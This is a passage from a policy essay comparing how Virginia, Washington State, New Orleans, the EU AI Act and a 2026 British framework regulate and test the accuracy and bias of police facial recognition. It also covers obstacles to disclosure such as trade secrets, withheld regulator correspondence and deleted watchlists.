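A legislature can order a test before anyone is harmed, but how much can be learned from it depends on the law's wording. Virginia's 2022 law lets police use face search software only if NIST has evaluated it and it had at least 98% true positives on one or more relevant sets of pictures and minimal variation between demographic groups.

The law does not set a false positive rate at which to measure the 98%, so software can reach it with a loose threshold or none at all. The result also depends on which pictures are used. Neurotechnology's 2023 algorithm would have reached 98% on NIST's mugshots but not on NIST's kiosk pictures, and a police force could fairly call mugshots relevant even if most of its probe images were CCTV stills.

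Washington State's law, in force since 2021, deals better with the vendor. A company that sells face recognition to a public agency must provide a way for outsiders to test it for accuracy and for unfair differences between groups. If an independent test finds material differences, the company has 90 days to start correcting them. It does not have to disclose proprietary data. Agencies must also test the software in operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal effects, and must explain how they will deal with independently measured error rates above 1%. That threshold needs a stated denominator, because the London police's errors at Oxford Circus in 2020 were below 1% of faces scanned but far above 1% of alerts.

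Some places instead require records of use. New Orleans makes its police report on each request for a face search, and *Politico* reviewed about a year of these reports in 2023. Of 15 completed searches, six produced a match, and three of them were wrong. Because the sample is so small, the true share of wrong matches could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Still, the ordinance produced a kind of count that British forces have never published.

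The European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems, which include software for identifying people at a distance, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare their accuracy measures in the instructions for use. The makers will still supply these figures, but authorities will be able to demand technical documents, test data and, in some circumstances, source code. Police systems are listed in a non-public part of the EU's register.

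These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as police facial recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, as the *National Law Review* reported in July 2026. For now, a European buyer who wants an accuracy test has to ask for one in the contract.

### The British plan

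The British government announced its own framework on 4 November 2026. The Home Office says the framework will make clear that any technology law enforcement uses must be "rigorously and independently tested" for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog will replace several existing roles, help write a legal code of practice and, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force using a system. The government plans to legislate through the Police Reform Bill. Its response also calls for systems to be properly evaluated, based on sound science and reviewed continually, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

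The promised bias testing only compares error rates between groups, so a system that missed half the wanted people in every group would pass. The continuing review could cover this gap, but only if it includes misses, which forces cannot count from their own records.

The promise is also not entirely new. Algorithms funded by the Home Office already had to be independently tested for bias, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*. The problem with the Cognitec software was that police chiefs knew of the bias about 15 months before the public and the ICO did. A law that required testing but set no deadline for publishing the results would allow the same delay.

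Campaigners have asked for more. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, wants a duty to publish evaluations and performance by demographic group, and access for researchers. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* proposes a model inspired by the EU's Act and a properly funded, independent oversight body. In its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, Statewatch says the oversight body should be able to approve or refuse every request for live use. Prior approval could prevent unjustified deployments, but JUSTICE's proposals would do more to show whether the software works. Outside researchers were able to find the problems in Epic's sepsis model because they had access to the records.

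William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the government's plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who will judge whether each use of the technology is effective. He also asked what audit powers the new body will have, and whether it will have the money and expertise to use them. The question about expertise is the most practical, because an inspector who can read a policy may not be able to tell whether "no statistically significant difference" means that two groups have similar error rates or that the test was too small to detect a difference.

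### What stands in the way

The Delhi Police refused to disclose an error rate, citing its supplier's trade secrets. This is a poor reason, because an outsider can measure error rates without the source code or training data, as the National Physical Laboratory did with software from four makers. Companies do have reasonable grounds for keeping their code and training data secret, since competitors could copy the code and the training sets may contain photographs of real people. Secrecy can also improve a test, which is why NIST does not release its test pictures.

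Contracts can hide results even when a company agrees to a test. The veterans' eye-screening study, for example, could not name the products it tested. A large buyer could prevent this by making publication of the results a condition of sale.

Police forces worry that disclosure will harm investigations or help people evade detection. That is a good reason to withhold a watchlist, because disclosing one would tell suspects that police are looking for them. It is a weaker reason to withhold a match threshold, because knowing that the threshold is 0.64 does not tell a wanted man how his own face will score. London's police publish their threshold and Essex's is also public, but the Home Office and the police chiefs' council still refuse to disclose the one for the national database.

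Regulators also withhold information. In April 2026 someone requested a year of correspondence between the ICO and the Metropolitan Police about facial recognition, and the ICO withheld part of it (*IC-493226-Q1V1*, 2026). Some of that may be proper, because forces may be franker with a regulator that keeps confidences, but it also means that outsiders cannot see what the ICO asked about accuracy or what the force replied.

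Deleted records are the hardest obstacle, because the police have a good reason to delete them. Oswald and colleagues point out that police routinely delete watchlists after a deployment, and without them nobody can check whether the cameras missed anyone. An auditor would also need the video, which shows the faces of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. The 2022 trial offers a way to avoid this, because the laboratory counted only the volunteers. Forces could repeat the trial every year with their current cameras and settings, and the new watchdog could choose the dates.
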